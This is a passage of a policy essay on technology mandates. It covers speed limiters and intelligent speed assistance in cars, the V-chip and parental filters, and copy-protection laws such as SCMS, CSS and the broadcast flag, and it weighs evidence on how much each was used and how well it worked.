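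In the United States, the American Trucking Associations and a group of large carriers petitioned for a speed limiter mandate. In 2016, two federal agencies proposed requiring limiters on vehicles over 26,000 pounds, with a maximum speed of 60, 65 or 68 mph. The agencies estimated that a 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year, worth at least $716 million, and $848 million in fuel and emissions. These two amounts add up to slightly more than $1.561 billion, the highest annual cost the agencies estimated for any of the three speeds.

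In 2022 one of the agencies announced that it would revive the plan, and received 15,638 comments. More than 15,000 opposed the plan and about 300 supported it in some way. Many independent truckers are paid by the mile and would have lost income. The agencies had also found that the rule could put small operators at a disadvantage, which may help explain why large carriers, many of which already limited their trucks' speed, were more supportive.

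The agencies dropped the proposal in July 2025. Their notice, FMCSA and NHTSA's *Speed Limiting Devices; Withdrawal* (2025), gives eight reasons, and two matter most. First, the 2016 estimate covered how limiters would affect the severity of crashes but not the number. Slower trucks have less severe crashes, but they may cause more crashes if cars hit them from behind or take risks to overtake, and the research on this is mixed. Second, automatic emergency braking, which was spreading anyway, might prevent some of the crashes that the agencies had expected limiters to make less severe.

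The second reason was legal. More than half the states allow speeds above 68 mph on some rural highways, so the limiter would in practice have been a national speed limit for trucks. Congress had repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and opponents argued that the agencies could not bring it back by requiring limiters.

The safety argument would be more convincing if the agencies had done more since 2016 to fill the gaps in their data. Europe's experience does not fill them, because its own evaluators could not detect the effect of a law in force for about two decades. Nearly all new heavy trucks in the United States already have an engine computer that can cap their speed, and operators may choose to use it. The proposal would therefore have added little equipment cost, and the dispute was almost entirely about who should set the cap.

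### Cars that know the local limit

A truck capped at 56 mph can still pass a school at 45. Intelligent speed assistance, the EU's name for intelligent speed adaptation (ISA), addresses lower speeds by identifying the limit on each stretch of road. A camera reads the signs, and a satellite receiver and digital map supply the limit where there is no sign. If the camera and map give different limits, a visible sign with a number on it takes precedence.

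The EU has required ISA in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. As the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* explains, makers can choose among four ways for the car to respond when the driver exceeds the limit:

- a flashing symbol followed by a sound
- a flashing symbol followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal
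- a pedal that pushes back against the foot straight away
- a speed control that holds the car to the limit.

According to the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, the most effective speed assistance systems cut engine power at the speed limit until the driver presses harder on the accelerator (*Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*). Some cars have had such systems since 2015.

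The sound is much weaker. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), it begins after six seconds if the car is just over the limit and after three seconds if it is 30% over. It must stop within five seconds, to avoid annoying the driver. It need not start again until the car drops below the limit, the driver lifts off the accelerator and presses it again, or the limit falls. A driver who stays at 150 km/h on a 130 km/h motorway will therefore hear it for up to five seconds and then not again, perhaps for an hour. The American seat-belt chime of 1975 also lasted only about five seconds, and it made no measurable difference to belt use.

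The European Commission's memorandum records that people it consulted questioned whether the warning sound would work and whether it would irritate drivers. ETSC's *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* objected that nobody had tested this kind of warning in a simulator or on the road. It cited a 2020 study in which drivers found sounds the most annoying of the options, and a survey by the carmakers' association which found drivers 90% likely to switch them off. The Commission kept the option despite these objections.

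Drivers can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. Unlike the belt buzzer of 1973, ISA cannot be silenced permanently, so a driver who makes three trips a day and wants it off for every trip has to switch it off more than a thousand times a year. How much this discourages people depends on how many steps it takes to switch the system off, and the regulation sets no minimum. It requires only that switching the system back on take no more actions than switching it off.

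### Why the EU did not require a hard cap

The regulation's main reason is that a car cannot always detect the limit. Signs may be missing, damaged or in the wrong place, and some set a limit without showing a number. Some limits depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, and ISA does not have to take these into account. The regulation therefore calls ISA a "best-effort driver assistance system" and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. It also says that the rules should not demand more than an average human driver could manage.

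To pass the approval test, the system has to show the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance on a real drive, and for at least 80% on each of three kinds of road. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year in a car that only just passes could cover 1,500 km of that with the wrong limit on the display. This is a nuisance if the system only warns the driver, but if it capped the car's speed and the driver could not override it, the car might be stuck at 50 km/h on a motorway.

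Letting drivers override the system reduces its expected benefit, by more than half according to the British estimates in the first section. But a limiter that drivers couldn't override would have been difficult to pass into law. When Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed requiring a speed governor in every new car sold in the state, fierce opposition forced him to weaken the bill, according to The Verge's *The surprisingly not-so-doomed effort to force U.S. drivers to stop speeding*. Gavin Newsom, the state's governor, vetoed even a version that required only a warning beep, Fortune reports.

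### Who switches it off

In small studies, Jamson found hints that the drivers who most need a voluntary limiter use it least. Lai and Carsten analysed larger British field trials, run between 2004 and 2006, of a limiter that drivers could override. They found that drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps needed most, and that the drivers who stood to gain most in safety were the most likely to override it. Counting active devices would therefore overstate the benefit.

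Those drivers had volunteered for a trial, and most had a system that physically resisted them. There is much less evidence about ordinary owners of new cars, whose systems beep instead. The carmakers' figure of 90% is a prediction from a survey, and people who say they will switch something off may not do so. The road safety charity Brake surveyed 2,016 British drivers in March 2025 for its *Vehicle safety technology* and found considerable support for making ISA compulsory. But Brake also describes a "sizable gap" between the technology cars have and the technology drivers use.

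The EU regulation provides a better method by requiring authorities, from July 2024, to send the Commission figures every six months for two years on how much of the time or distance drivers had ISA switched on and how often they overrode it. Manufacturers supply these figures separately for each type of feedback, so the data could show whether sounds work less well than pedals. However, manufacturers may collect the data from their own test fleets or from owners who agree to share it, and habitual speeders are probably less likely to volunteer. The regulation also forbids ISA from recording each time the driver speeds, beyond what the system needs to work. This protects privacy and prevents anyone from using ISA to punish a driver afterwards.

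### Errors where the limit changes

Drivers have more reason to switch ISA off if it is often wrong. In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars and rates them for insurers, published results from driving three new cars on real roads. For each car, it reported the share of the distance for which the car had the right limit, which is the EU's measure, and the share of limit changes where the car got the new limit right. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) gives the best and worst results, and Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* names the cars.

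| Car | Correct by distance | Correct where the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS (worst) | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 (best) | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Both cars identified the speed limit correctly over more than 90% of the distance driven, the EU's threshold. But the MG was wrong at about one in four changes of speed limit, and the BMW, which was almost perfect by distance, was wrong at about one in ten. Thatcham allowed a delay of up to two seconds before counting an error, so these were not just slightly slow readings.

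The two scores differ because long stretches with a single limit make up most of the distance. Suppose a commuter drives 40 km, including 30 km of motorway, and the limit changes twelve times. If the car misreads three of the changes, for 1 km each, it is right for 92.5% of the distance but at only 75% of the changes. In Thatcham's figures, the MG was wrong at 25.7% of the changes but over only 8.7% of the distance, so a typical wrong reading lasted about a third as long as the average stretch between changes. The BMW's wrong readings typically lasted about a sixth as long as that stretch.

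Drivers holding one speed on a motorway hardly notice whether the speed limit display is right. They notice when they enter a village or leave roadworks, because they have to change speed and the car may sound a warning. The approval test gives these moments very little weight. Some carmakers cheated on exhaust emissions tests, but none had to cheat to pass this one. Their cars met the standard, which measured how much of the road ISA covers rather than how often drivers have to deal with its mistakes.

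If the car reads a 30 mph limit as 40, it gives no warning when it should, and the driver may never know. If it reads the limit as too low, it gives a false warning, and it may brake hard if its cruise control follows the displayed limit. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. That ought to be easy to fix, and a Thatcham engineer suggests filtering out any number that isn't a legal limit in the country.

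Thatcham says drivers lose confidence in such systems and turn them off. This is plausible, but its test measured how accurate the systems were, not whether drivers used them. Its sample of three cars was also small, though Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. British roads may be a slightly unfair place to judge an EU rule. Awan and Autocar both write that ISA became compulsory in Britain in 2024, but the RAC, a British motoring organisation, said at the time in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* that it was not, although makers were unlikely to go to the expense of removing it.

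Thatcham wants regulators to add the second measure to the approval test. Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars, has moved faster. It had rated the speed assistance in both the MG and the BMW's model range "adequate". According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, it used a route of only 100 km until 2025 and has since adopted much longer drives in several countries. Its draft protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), gives equal points for accuracy by distance and by event, and requires more than 80% on each. With Thatcham's scores, the BMW would earn both sets of points and the MG only one. Carmakers can ignore a star rating, but buyers can see it, so it could lead makers to improve the systems before the EU changes the law.

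### Limiters for convicted speeders

American states have started to order a stricter device for a much smaller group of drivers. Virginia's programme began on 1 July 2026 and was the first to operate fully. Judges there can order a limiter for drivers convicted of going over 100 mph, according to WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*. The state may also require one for racing or too many penalty points, as an alternative to suspending the driver's licence, according to Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*.

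The device uses satellite positioning to look up the speed limit and stops the car from accelerating past it. Hurd (2026) reports in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that an override lets the driver go 5 mph faster for 30 seconds, at most twice each time they start the car. The device cannot brake or switch off the engine.

The supervision resembles that of alcohol interlocks. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires offenders to fit a limiter to every vehicle they own and forbids them to drive any vehicle without one. The device must log attempts to defeat it and be able to send its data to the authorities within 24 hours. Tampering carries up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025). Borrowing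 a friend's car is still an obvious way to evade the limiter, and the log in the offender's own car would show only that the car had not moved.

Harmon (2026) reports in *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months* that after three months the programme had received 145 referrals and had 90 devices on the road. By November about 100 drivers had a device, and the authorities had caught one driver tampering. Hurd writes that offenders offered either the limiter or a licence only for commuting tend to choose the limiter. Supporters see this as an advantage, because many people with suspended licences drive anyway.

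Some drivers have complained that the device places them on the wrong road. Hurd gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway that the limiter wrongly places on a 35 mph street alongside. The override would then allow only 40 mph, for half a minute, in traffic moving much faster. This error could cause a crash, whereas in a European car it would cause an unnecessary beep. Virginia's law requires that the limiter not impede the safe operation of the car, and that condition may be hard to meet without a camera wherever two roads run close together.

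Data from a hundred drivers over a few months are too limited to show whether the limiters prevent crashes or reoffending. Other states are going ahead anyway. Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* that Illinois passed a law in June 2026 requiring a limiter after two offences in a year. Washington, New Mexico, Georgia, Maryland and New York City are also setting up programmes, and legislators in ten more states introduced bills this year. If the limiters work like alcohol interlocks, they will reduce speeding while they are installed but have little effect once removed.

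## The V-chip and other controls left to the user

Since January 2000, American law has required almost every new television to contain a V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. The law binds only manufacturers, so parents do not have to use the chip. A new set blocks nothing until somebody finds the right menu, chooses what to block and sets a password. Speed assistance in European cars, by contrast, switches back on at every start.

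### From the network to the screen

The companies that make and show programmes also rate them. According to *Joint Comments* (2026), filed by three trade associations (the Motion Picture Association, the National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA), staff at producers and networks give each episode one of six age ratings, from TV-Y (all children) to TV-MA (adults). They can add letters for particular content, such as V for violence or D for suggestive dialogue. News, sport and advertisements carry no rating.

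Broadcasters send the rating with the programme. In analogue signals, they put it in line 21 of the short gap between pictures, a line that also carried closed captions. Digital signals carry it as data. The television compares each rating with the parent's settings. If the parent has blocked that rating, the set must mute the sound, black out the picture and remove the captions, under the eCFR's *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*. Blocking TV-PG can automatically block the stricter TV-14 and TV-MA as well. Parents can also combine the two kinds of rating, for instance to block TV-14 programmes only if they are violent. They can lift the block with the password.

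Under the same rule, a television set should not block unrated programmes by default. News is unrated, so even violent coverage gets through unless the set allows parents to change that setting and a parent does so too.

### What Congress required

The mandate comes from section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, reprinted in *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation* by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. Every television with a screen of 13 inches or more had to let viewers "block display of all programs with a common rating". Congress left the start date to the FCC, which first proposed July 1998. Manufacturers replied that a television takes 18 to 24 months to design, so the FCC's *Technical Requirements To Enable Blocking of Video Programming Based on Program Ratings* (1998) gave them until 1 July 1999 to equip half their models and until 1 January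 2000 to equip the rest. The order exempted computers that receive video over the internet, an exemption that matters much more now than it did in 1998.

The V-chip works only if programmes are rated, and Congress was much less strict about the ratings than about the chip itself. It gave the industry a year to write a voluntary system that the FCC found acceptable. If the industry failed, the FCC would issue its own guidelines, but it could not make anyone rate a programme. Many television executives opposed the chip because they feared losing viewers and advertising, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011). Under political pressure, they agreed at a meeting with President Clinton in February 1996 to write the ratings. The first version gave only ages. In 1997, after complaints from Congress and parents' groups, most of the industry added letters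 for types of content, such as violence. NBC kept only the age ratings, so a parent who used the violence letter to block programmes would still have received NBC's violent ones.

### How few parents used it

The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* reports a telephone survey of 800 parents in May and June 2001. Forty per cent owned a television with a V-chip, and 17% of those owners used the chip, or about 7% of all parents. Among the owners, 53% did not know their set had the chip. A later Kaiser survey, published in 2007 and summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that 15% of all parents used the chip.

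| Of every 100 parents | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned an equipped set and knew it | 19 | about 36 |
| Used the chip | 7 | 15 |
| Users as a share of those who knew | 36% | 42% |

The first row follows from the other figures. Use doubled mainly because the number of parents who knew they had a chip nearly doubled, while those who knew became only slightly more likely to use it. If all 40 owners in 2001 had known about the chip and used it at the same 36% rate, there would have been 14 users instead of 7. That estimate is probably too high, because parents who want to block programmes are more likely to find out that they can.

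In 2007 the FCC concluded that the V-chip had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent television. The industry board that oversees the ratings announced record satisfaction and usage in a December 2024 release, cited in a Congressional Equality Caucus (2026) letter, but those figures are for the rating system, which parents can consult without using the chip.

### Families who were given the chip

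Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, followed 150 Philadelphia families for a year from November 1999. Each family had a child aged 7 to 10, and the researchers gave 110 of the families a new 27-inch television with a V-chip. In 58 of those homes they showed the mother how to program the chip and explained the ratings. In the other 52 they only pointed out the parental controls along with other features. They hid the purpose of the study, and only 11% of parents guessed it, so few can have used the chip to please the researchers.

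| After one year | Shown how to use it | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip switched on | 10% | 6% |
| Tried it, but not on at the last visit | 26% | 17% |
| Never tried it | 64% | 77% |

Jordan and Woodard call the difference in how many families tried the chip significant, but by a standard two-sided test, a gap this large would appear about 13% of the time even if instruction made no difference. Nearly two-thirds of the mothers who had a personal lesson never tried the chip. The remaining 40 families received money instead of a television. Five of them acquired a television with the chip during the year. Two of those five realised they had the chip, and none used it.

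### Why parents left it off

Ignorance explains part of this. Kaiser's Victoria Rideout said in the Los Angeles Times' *Parents Divided on Kids and TV* that nobody had made an organised effort to inform parents, because nobody stood to profit from the chip. In Philadelphia, 35% of the families said their new set could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. But ignorance can't explain all of it, because most parents who knew about the chip didn't use it either.

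The V-chip's menus were very hard to use. Parents had to get through at least five of them before they disappeared from the screen. The last step was to lock the settings with a password, and several families missed it without realising that their sets were blocking nothing. Of the 33 families who tried the chip, 10 said they could not get it to work. Only 27% of mothers thought they could set it to block violent TV-MA programmes.

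Jordan and Woodard then removed this obstacle for 28 of the families by programming the chip to the parents' wishes and asking them to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, and 23 of the 25 whose answers were reported said they were very or somewhat likely to go on using it. But these families had agreed to keep the chip on, and parents who say they will continue may not. Most had also chosen to block only programmes rated TV-14 or TV-MA, so the chip generally didn't block their children's favourites. Still, this is the best evidence that many parents would accept a chip if someone else set it up.

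Distrust of the ratings is a weaker explanation for the chip's low use. Parents have some reason for distrust, since networks have an incentive to rate leniently: a stricter rating may lose them viewers in homes that block the programme. In Kaiser's 2001 survey, 40% of parents who had used the ratings thought that most shows were not accurately rated. Yet 56% of all parents had used the ratings to decide what their children could watch, eight times as many as used the chip, and 92% of those who had consulted them found them useful. Distrust may put parents off the chip somewhat more than off the ratings, because they can allow for a rating's faults when they read it themselves but not when the chip applies it.

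Among the Philadelphia families who never tried the chip, 32% said they didn't need it and another 23% said they trusted their children to choose sensibly. Some may have been making excuses for not reading the manual, but several parents said the chip would be useful once their children were old enough to stay home alone, which suggests they had thought about it. For most families, the benefit was probably too small to justify the frustration of setting up the chip.

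### Is low use a failure?

The three trade associations argue that ratings help even parents who block nothing, and that blocking is only one of several ways to supervise what children watch. This is reasonable, because an optional tool isn't meant for everybody, and a family that watches television together loses nothing by leaving the chip off. On this view, the V-chip should be judged by whether people who want to block programmes can do so. In the 2007 survey, 61% of parents who had used the V-chip found it very useful.

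By that standard the Philadelphia results are still poor. Nine families had the chip on at the end of the year, while ten had tried to use it and failed. The 35% who thought their set had no such feature never tried. Better menus would have fixed much of this without making anything compulsory.

The defence also depends on the law's purpose. Congress said it wanted to empower parents, but it also found that the average child would see 8,000 murders on television by the end of elementary school. A tool that works only when a parent acts does least for children whose parents pay little attention. The study had too few users to show whether such parents ever switched the chip on. Even when active, the chip controlled only one television. Families in the follow-up had four on average, and mothers pointed out that a determined child could watch on an older set.

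### Why the mandate survived

Congress repealed the seat-belt interlock requirement after about a year, but the V-chip requirement has lasted almost 27 years. Owners who never opened the V-chip menu could use their new televisions just as they had used their old ones, so they had little to complain to Congress about. Networks kept control of the ratings, which weakened the constitutional case against the law, and executives chose not to challenge it immediately.

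The chip became useful to its former opponents. Next TV's *Parental Control* describes an industry campaign that taught parents to activate it in six "easy" steps, and quotes a supporter who hoped the campaign would make stricter legislation unnecessary. Leaving the decision to parents protected the mandate from challenge, but it also meant that most sets would never block anything.

The ratings have caused more political trouble than the chip. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on whether children's programmes with "gender identity themes" should have different ratings or descriptions, saying that parents had complained of getting no notice. Edward Markey, now a senator, wrote the V-chip legislation in the House. Senator Markey's office (2026) condemned the inquiry as an attempt to use that law to pressure the ratings system, and Markey (2026) pointed out that the law gives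 the FCC no authority to rate programmes for their political or religious content. A system built to label violence can be used to label other things, which is the risk behind Lessig's question of whether a rule reaches further than its purpose.

### Filters and age signals on phones

State legislators have since turned to phones, and some have required filters to be on by default for minors. Utah passed a filter law in 2021 that would take effect only if five other states enacted similar ones (Alabama Public Radio, 2023). A second law, Utah Code's *Filter required* (2024), requires a phone or tablet to ask the user's age during set-up and to switch on a filter automatically if the answer is under 18. An adult with the password can turn it off. The filter must cover only browsers and search engines that the manufacturer owns or controls (Utah Legislature, *S.B. 104*, as amended, 2024), so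 a user may be able to avoid it with a different browser. Alabama's Senate approved a similar bill by 28 to 5 in April 2025 (Route Fifty, *Alabama Senate passes bills requiring device filters, app store age checks*, 2025).

The Libertas Institute's *SB 104*, which opposed the Utah bill, argued that phones already had parental controls and that some parents just had difficulty finding them. The V-chip studies support this argument, but they also support the bill's remedy, because parents don't have to find a filter that turns on automatically.

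From 1 January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to send apps a signal of the user's age instead of filtering content. They must ask for the user's age or birth date at account set-up and pass apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) confirmed the start date in late November. The law does not require identity documents or face scans (IEEE Standards Association, *California's Online Age Verification Bill*). An amendment that became law in September (CalMatters, 2026) exempts suppliers of operating systems that anyone may copy, modify and redistribute (California Legislature, *Age verification signals*, 2026). Under a similar Illinois law, device makers collect the age bracket and apps have to act on it (Rudra, *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start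 Reporting Your Kid's Age*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect in 2028 (Reed, *Children social media law signed despite first amendment concerns*, 2026).

Texas went furthest, with a law that requires app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's approval for each app a minor downloads. A federal judge blocked it before its start date of 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Use App Store Controls to Keep Online Content From Minors*. The judge found that the law probably violates the First Amendment because it restricts lawful speech and covers nearly all apps. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reported in June that an appeals court had suspended the judge's order in May and that challengers had asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

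| Law | What happens if the parent does nothing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| V-chip | The set blocks nothing | In force |
| Utah filter | The filter is on if the stated age is under 18 | Enacted, for devices made since January 2025 |
| California age signal | The system sends the stated age bracket to apps but blocks nothing itself | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois age signal | The device collects the age bracket, and any restriction is up to the apps | Starts in 2028 |
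| Texas app store checks | A minor cannot download apps | Before the courts in June 2026 |

Automatic filters and signals remove the menus that the Philadelphia mothers failed to navigate, but they depend on a truthful answer about the user's age at set-up. A 14-year-old who sets up a phone alone can claim to be 30, and a tablet registered to a parent may treat every child in the house as an adult. Utah's bill originally required the device to "determine" the user's age, but legislators changed it to require the device to ask for it. A reliable check would catch more false answers, but it would also require adults to prove their age before using their own phones.

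## Copy protection required by law

Unlike a V-chip, which blocks only what the television's owner wants blocked, copy protection restricts the owner, who would usually be better off without it. In 1992 Congress required digital audio recorders to prevent users from making copies of copies, and in 1998 it required video cassette recorders to respond to an anti-copying signal. Both rules are still law, but hardly anyone now buys the machines they cover. Two broader plans, one for digital televisions and one for nearly all digital devices, never took effect. Film studios encrypted their DVDs, which no law required, and relied on a law against breaking the encryption.

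### A recorder that refuses a copy of a copy

A cassette copied from a record sounds worse than the record, and a copy of that cassette sounds even worse. Digital recording, which reached home users in the 1980s, removed this limit on copying. O'Scannlain (1999) explains in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that one digital recording can yield thousands of near-perfect copies, and so can each of the copies.

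The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to restore a limit on copying. Section 1002 of *Title 17*, the US copyright code, bans making, importing or distributing digital audio recorders that lack the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an equivalent. The Act also bans devices and services whose main purpose or effect is to circumvent the system, and requires manufacturers and importers to pay a royalty of 2% of each recorder's wholesale price.

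The record companies and the electronics industry had both recommended SCMS before Congress acted. *Technical Reference Document for the Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990* (Waxman, 1990) set out its rules for an earlier bill. A digital audio signal carries inaudible status data in blocks of 192 bits, and SCMS relies mainly on two of them. One indicates whether the copyright owner asserts protection, and the other whether the source is an original, such as a disc from a shop, or a copy. The recorder checks both bits to determine whether recording is allowed. If it is, the recorder writes a two-bit code on the new tape: 00 for unprotected material, 11 for a protected original and 10 for a protected copy.

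Suppose someone buys a protected CD and has several digital tape recorders.

| Attempt | Status the recorder receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CD to tape A | Protected, original | Records, and marks tape A as 10 |
| CD to tape B | Protected, original | Records, and marks tape B as 10 |
| Tape A to tape C | Protected, copy | Refuses |
| Tape A to tape C through an analogue cable | None | Records, and marks tape C as 11 |

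The owner can make any number of tapes from the CD, but nobody can make a direct digital copy of those tapes. The last row shows a way round the system. An analogue signal carries no status bits, so the recorder treats the music as an original and allows another generation of copies. Each analogue copy loses a little sound quality, which partly restores the old natural limit on copying.

### Why computers were outside the law

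SCMS works only if every machine in the chain passes on and obeys the status bits. Computers did neither, and by the late 1990s people were using them to copy music. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia was selling the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the large record companies, sued Diamond because the Rio lacked SCMS and the company paid no royalty.

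A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond in June 1999 because the Rio did not meet the Act's definition of a digital audio recording device. The definition covers a machine only if the main purpose of its recording function is to copy "digital musical recordings". The Act defines these as objects, such as CDs and tapes, that contain only sounds and incidental material. The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive, which doesn't qualify because it also contains programs. The computer itself was exempt because people use it mainly for other things, as a Senate report had said before the Act passed.

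The lower court had worried that this reading would make the law ineffective, since anyone could remove the restrictions on music by passing it through a computer. O’Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but thought Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. Fitting SCMS to the Rio would also have been pointless. MP3 files generally had no status codes, and an SCMS recorder has to accept music without codes and mark its own copy as an original, which other recorders could then copy. The Rio could not send its files to another device, so even without SCMS it allowed less copying than SCMS permits.

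Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love with My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device* explains that a later court applied the same reasoning to cars that copy CDs onto a built-in hard drive. SCMS therefore remained compulsory in digital tape recorders, MiniDisc recorders and similar machines, while listeners moved to computers and players that were not required to have it. The share of units fitted, as used in the first section's formula, may have been close to 100% for the products the law covered, but those products came to account for almost none of the copying.

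### Video recorders with a compulsory weakness

Section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) contains a narrower mandate. Video cassette recorders have a circuit, called automatic gain control, that adjusts the strength of the incoming signal. Studios had learned to add pulses to their tapes, outside the visible picture, that cause this circuit to set the wrong strength. The tape plays normally on a television, but a copy is dim or unstable.

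This trick works only on recorders that react to the pulses, and a manufacturer could have attracted buyers with one that ignored them. The DMCA prevented this. Its text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, requires each new VHS recorder, from 18 months after enactment, either to refuse a protected signal or to produce a copy with a "meaningfully distorted or degraded display". Beta, a nearly obsolete rival format, was exempt until annual sales reached 1,000.

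Congress also limited what studios could do with the technology. They may use it to protect tapes they sell and programmes for which viewers pay individually. On subscription channels, they may stop viewers from copying their recordings but not from making them. They may not use it to stop people from recording ordinary free television. This bargain is more careful than the one on audio because it restricts the studios as well as the machines. But it too applies to a particular product, a machine that records analogue signals on tape, and did not extend to the digital recorders that replaced it.

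### DVD encryption and the law behind it

Apart from this rule on video recorders, section 1201 does not generally require makers of electronics or computers to design their products to respond to copy protection. It protects restrictions that copyright owners have chosen.

In 1996 the film studios and the electronics and computer industries developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts films on DVDs. A player needs a secret key to decrypt them. Manufacturers could get keys only by signing a licence that obliged them to keep the keys secret and to prevent copying to a computer's hard drive. No statute required manufacturers to sign, but a player without a key could not show the studios' films.

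SCMS needs a legal mandate because it only puts a mark on music that any machine can read, and a manufacturer could build a machine that ignores the mark. A machine can't play an encrypted film without a key, so a studio can enforce its terms without a mandate by refusing keys to manufacturers who won't accept them. The studio then depends on the keys staying secret.

The keys for decrypting DVDs stayed secret for about two years after the first films came out on DVD. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart the software of a licensed player and extracted what they needed to decrypt a disc. Johansen seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player. Their program, DeCSS, copied a film to a computer in a form that other people could play and share.

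The DMCA bans bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, supplying tools for doing so, and supplying tools to defeat protection against copying. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act or device. Wilful violations for profit can bring up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

Eight studios used the ban on tools to sue Eric Corley, a magazine publisher who had posted DeCSS and links to other copies. In 2000 they won an order against both the posting and the linking, and an appeals court upheld it in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the appeal as setting a framework for judging the law's constitutionality. By then hundreds of other websites had posted the program and people were printing it on T-shirts, so the studios could not withdraw it from circulation.

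Another private restriction failed because manufacturers gave up on it. DVDs carry a region code so that, for example, an American player will not play a disc sold in India. According to Pluralistic's *How to Fix Cars By Breaking “Felony Contempt of Business Model”*, by the campaigner Cory Doctorow, small Asian companies advertised and sold players without this lock. Large manufacturers lost sales to them and began making players whose lock was easy to switch off. Doctorow fiercely opposes such restrictions, but his account fits the incentives, since buyers wanted the lock gone and a manufacturer could profit by removing it.

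### The broadcast flag and the Hollings bill

American broadcasters send free digital television unencrypted, so that anyone with a receiver can watch. Studios therefore could not protect it as they had protected DVDs. They asked the FCC for a broadcast flag, a code in the signal marking programmes that receivers should not redistribute, for instance over the internet. Like the SCMS bits, the flag would work only if every receiver was designed to comply with it.

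The studios and broadcasters warned that without protection, the best programmes would move to pay television. Thousands of people objected, and critics argued that the flag would not protect programmes adequately and would hold back new products. The FCC admitted that mass redistribution was "not imminent" but thought it was coming. In November 2003 it required all digital television receivers made from 1 July 2005 to comply with the flag.

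Nine groups representing libraries and consumers challenged the rule. To bring the case, they had to show that the rule would harm at least one of their members, and they found an example at North Carolina State University. Librarians there helped a lecturer put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a distance-learning course. This was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it, because a device could not distinguish lawful teaching from piracy.

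The court decided *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005) on a different ground, holding that Congress had given the FCC power over televisions while they receive a broadcast, but not over what they do with the programme afterwards. The decision cancelled the rule (Welborn, 2005, *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*). It came less than two months before manufacturers had to comply, so nobody found out whether the flag would have worked. The V-chip was not open to the same challenge, because Congress had explicitly required it.

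Congress had already considered a much wider mandate. In March 2002 Senator Fritz Hollings of South Carolina proposed the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which would have required copy protection in almost any device that could play or copy digital works. The industries would have had to agree on a standard, and the FCC would have imposed one if they could not. The bill never came to a vote.

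The Hollings bill probably failed mainly because it was so broad. The 1992 Act rested on an agreement between the record companies and the makers of audio equipment, and it did not cover computers. The Hollings bill covered computers and their software, and the computer industry fought it. Computers were useful because they could run any program, and the bill would have required manufacturers to block some programs, mainly for Hollywood's benefit.

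The technical case against the bill was also strong. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), made it later that year. One way to carry out such a mandate was to hide a watermark in each film or song and require every device to look for it. Simple changes to the file could remove every watermark the engineers knew of or make it unreadable. Most schemes also put the same secret key in every detector, so anyone who extracted the key from one device could defeat every other detector too. Users could replace a software detector, and the engineers expected a hardware one to be useless within days of release, though customers would expect the device to last for years.

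### One unprotected copy

Biddle and colleagues made an argument that also applies to copy protection the law doesn't require. They assumed that some users will have a copyable version of any widely sold work, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users to each other. If so, a single failure is enough to defeat the protection, because once an expert removes it from one copy, everyone else can download that copy.

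A copy protection system is weak in the "break once, break everywhere" sense if a method that breaks one device also breaks the rest, as was the case with CSS. A system that requires a new attack on each device is still vulnerable, because a film taken from one device plays on all the others.

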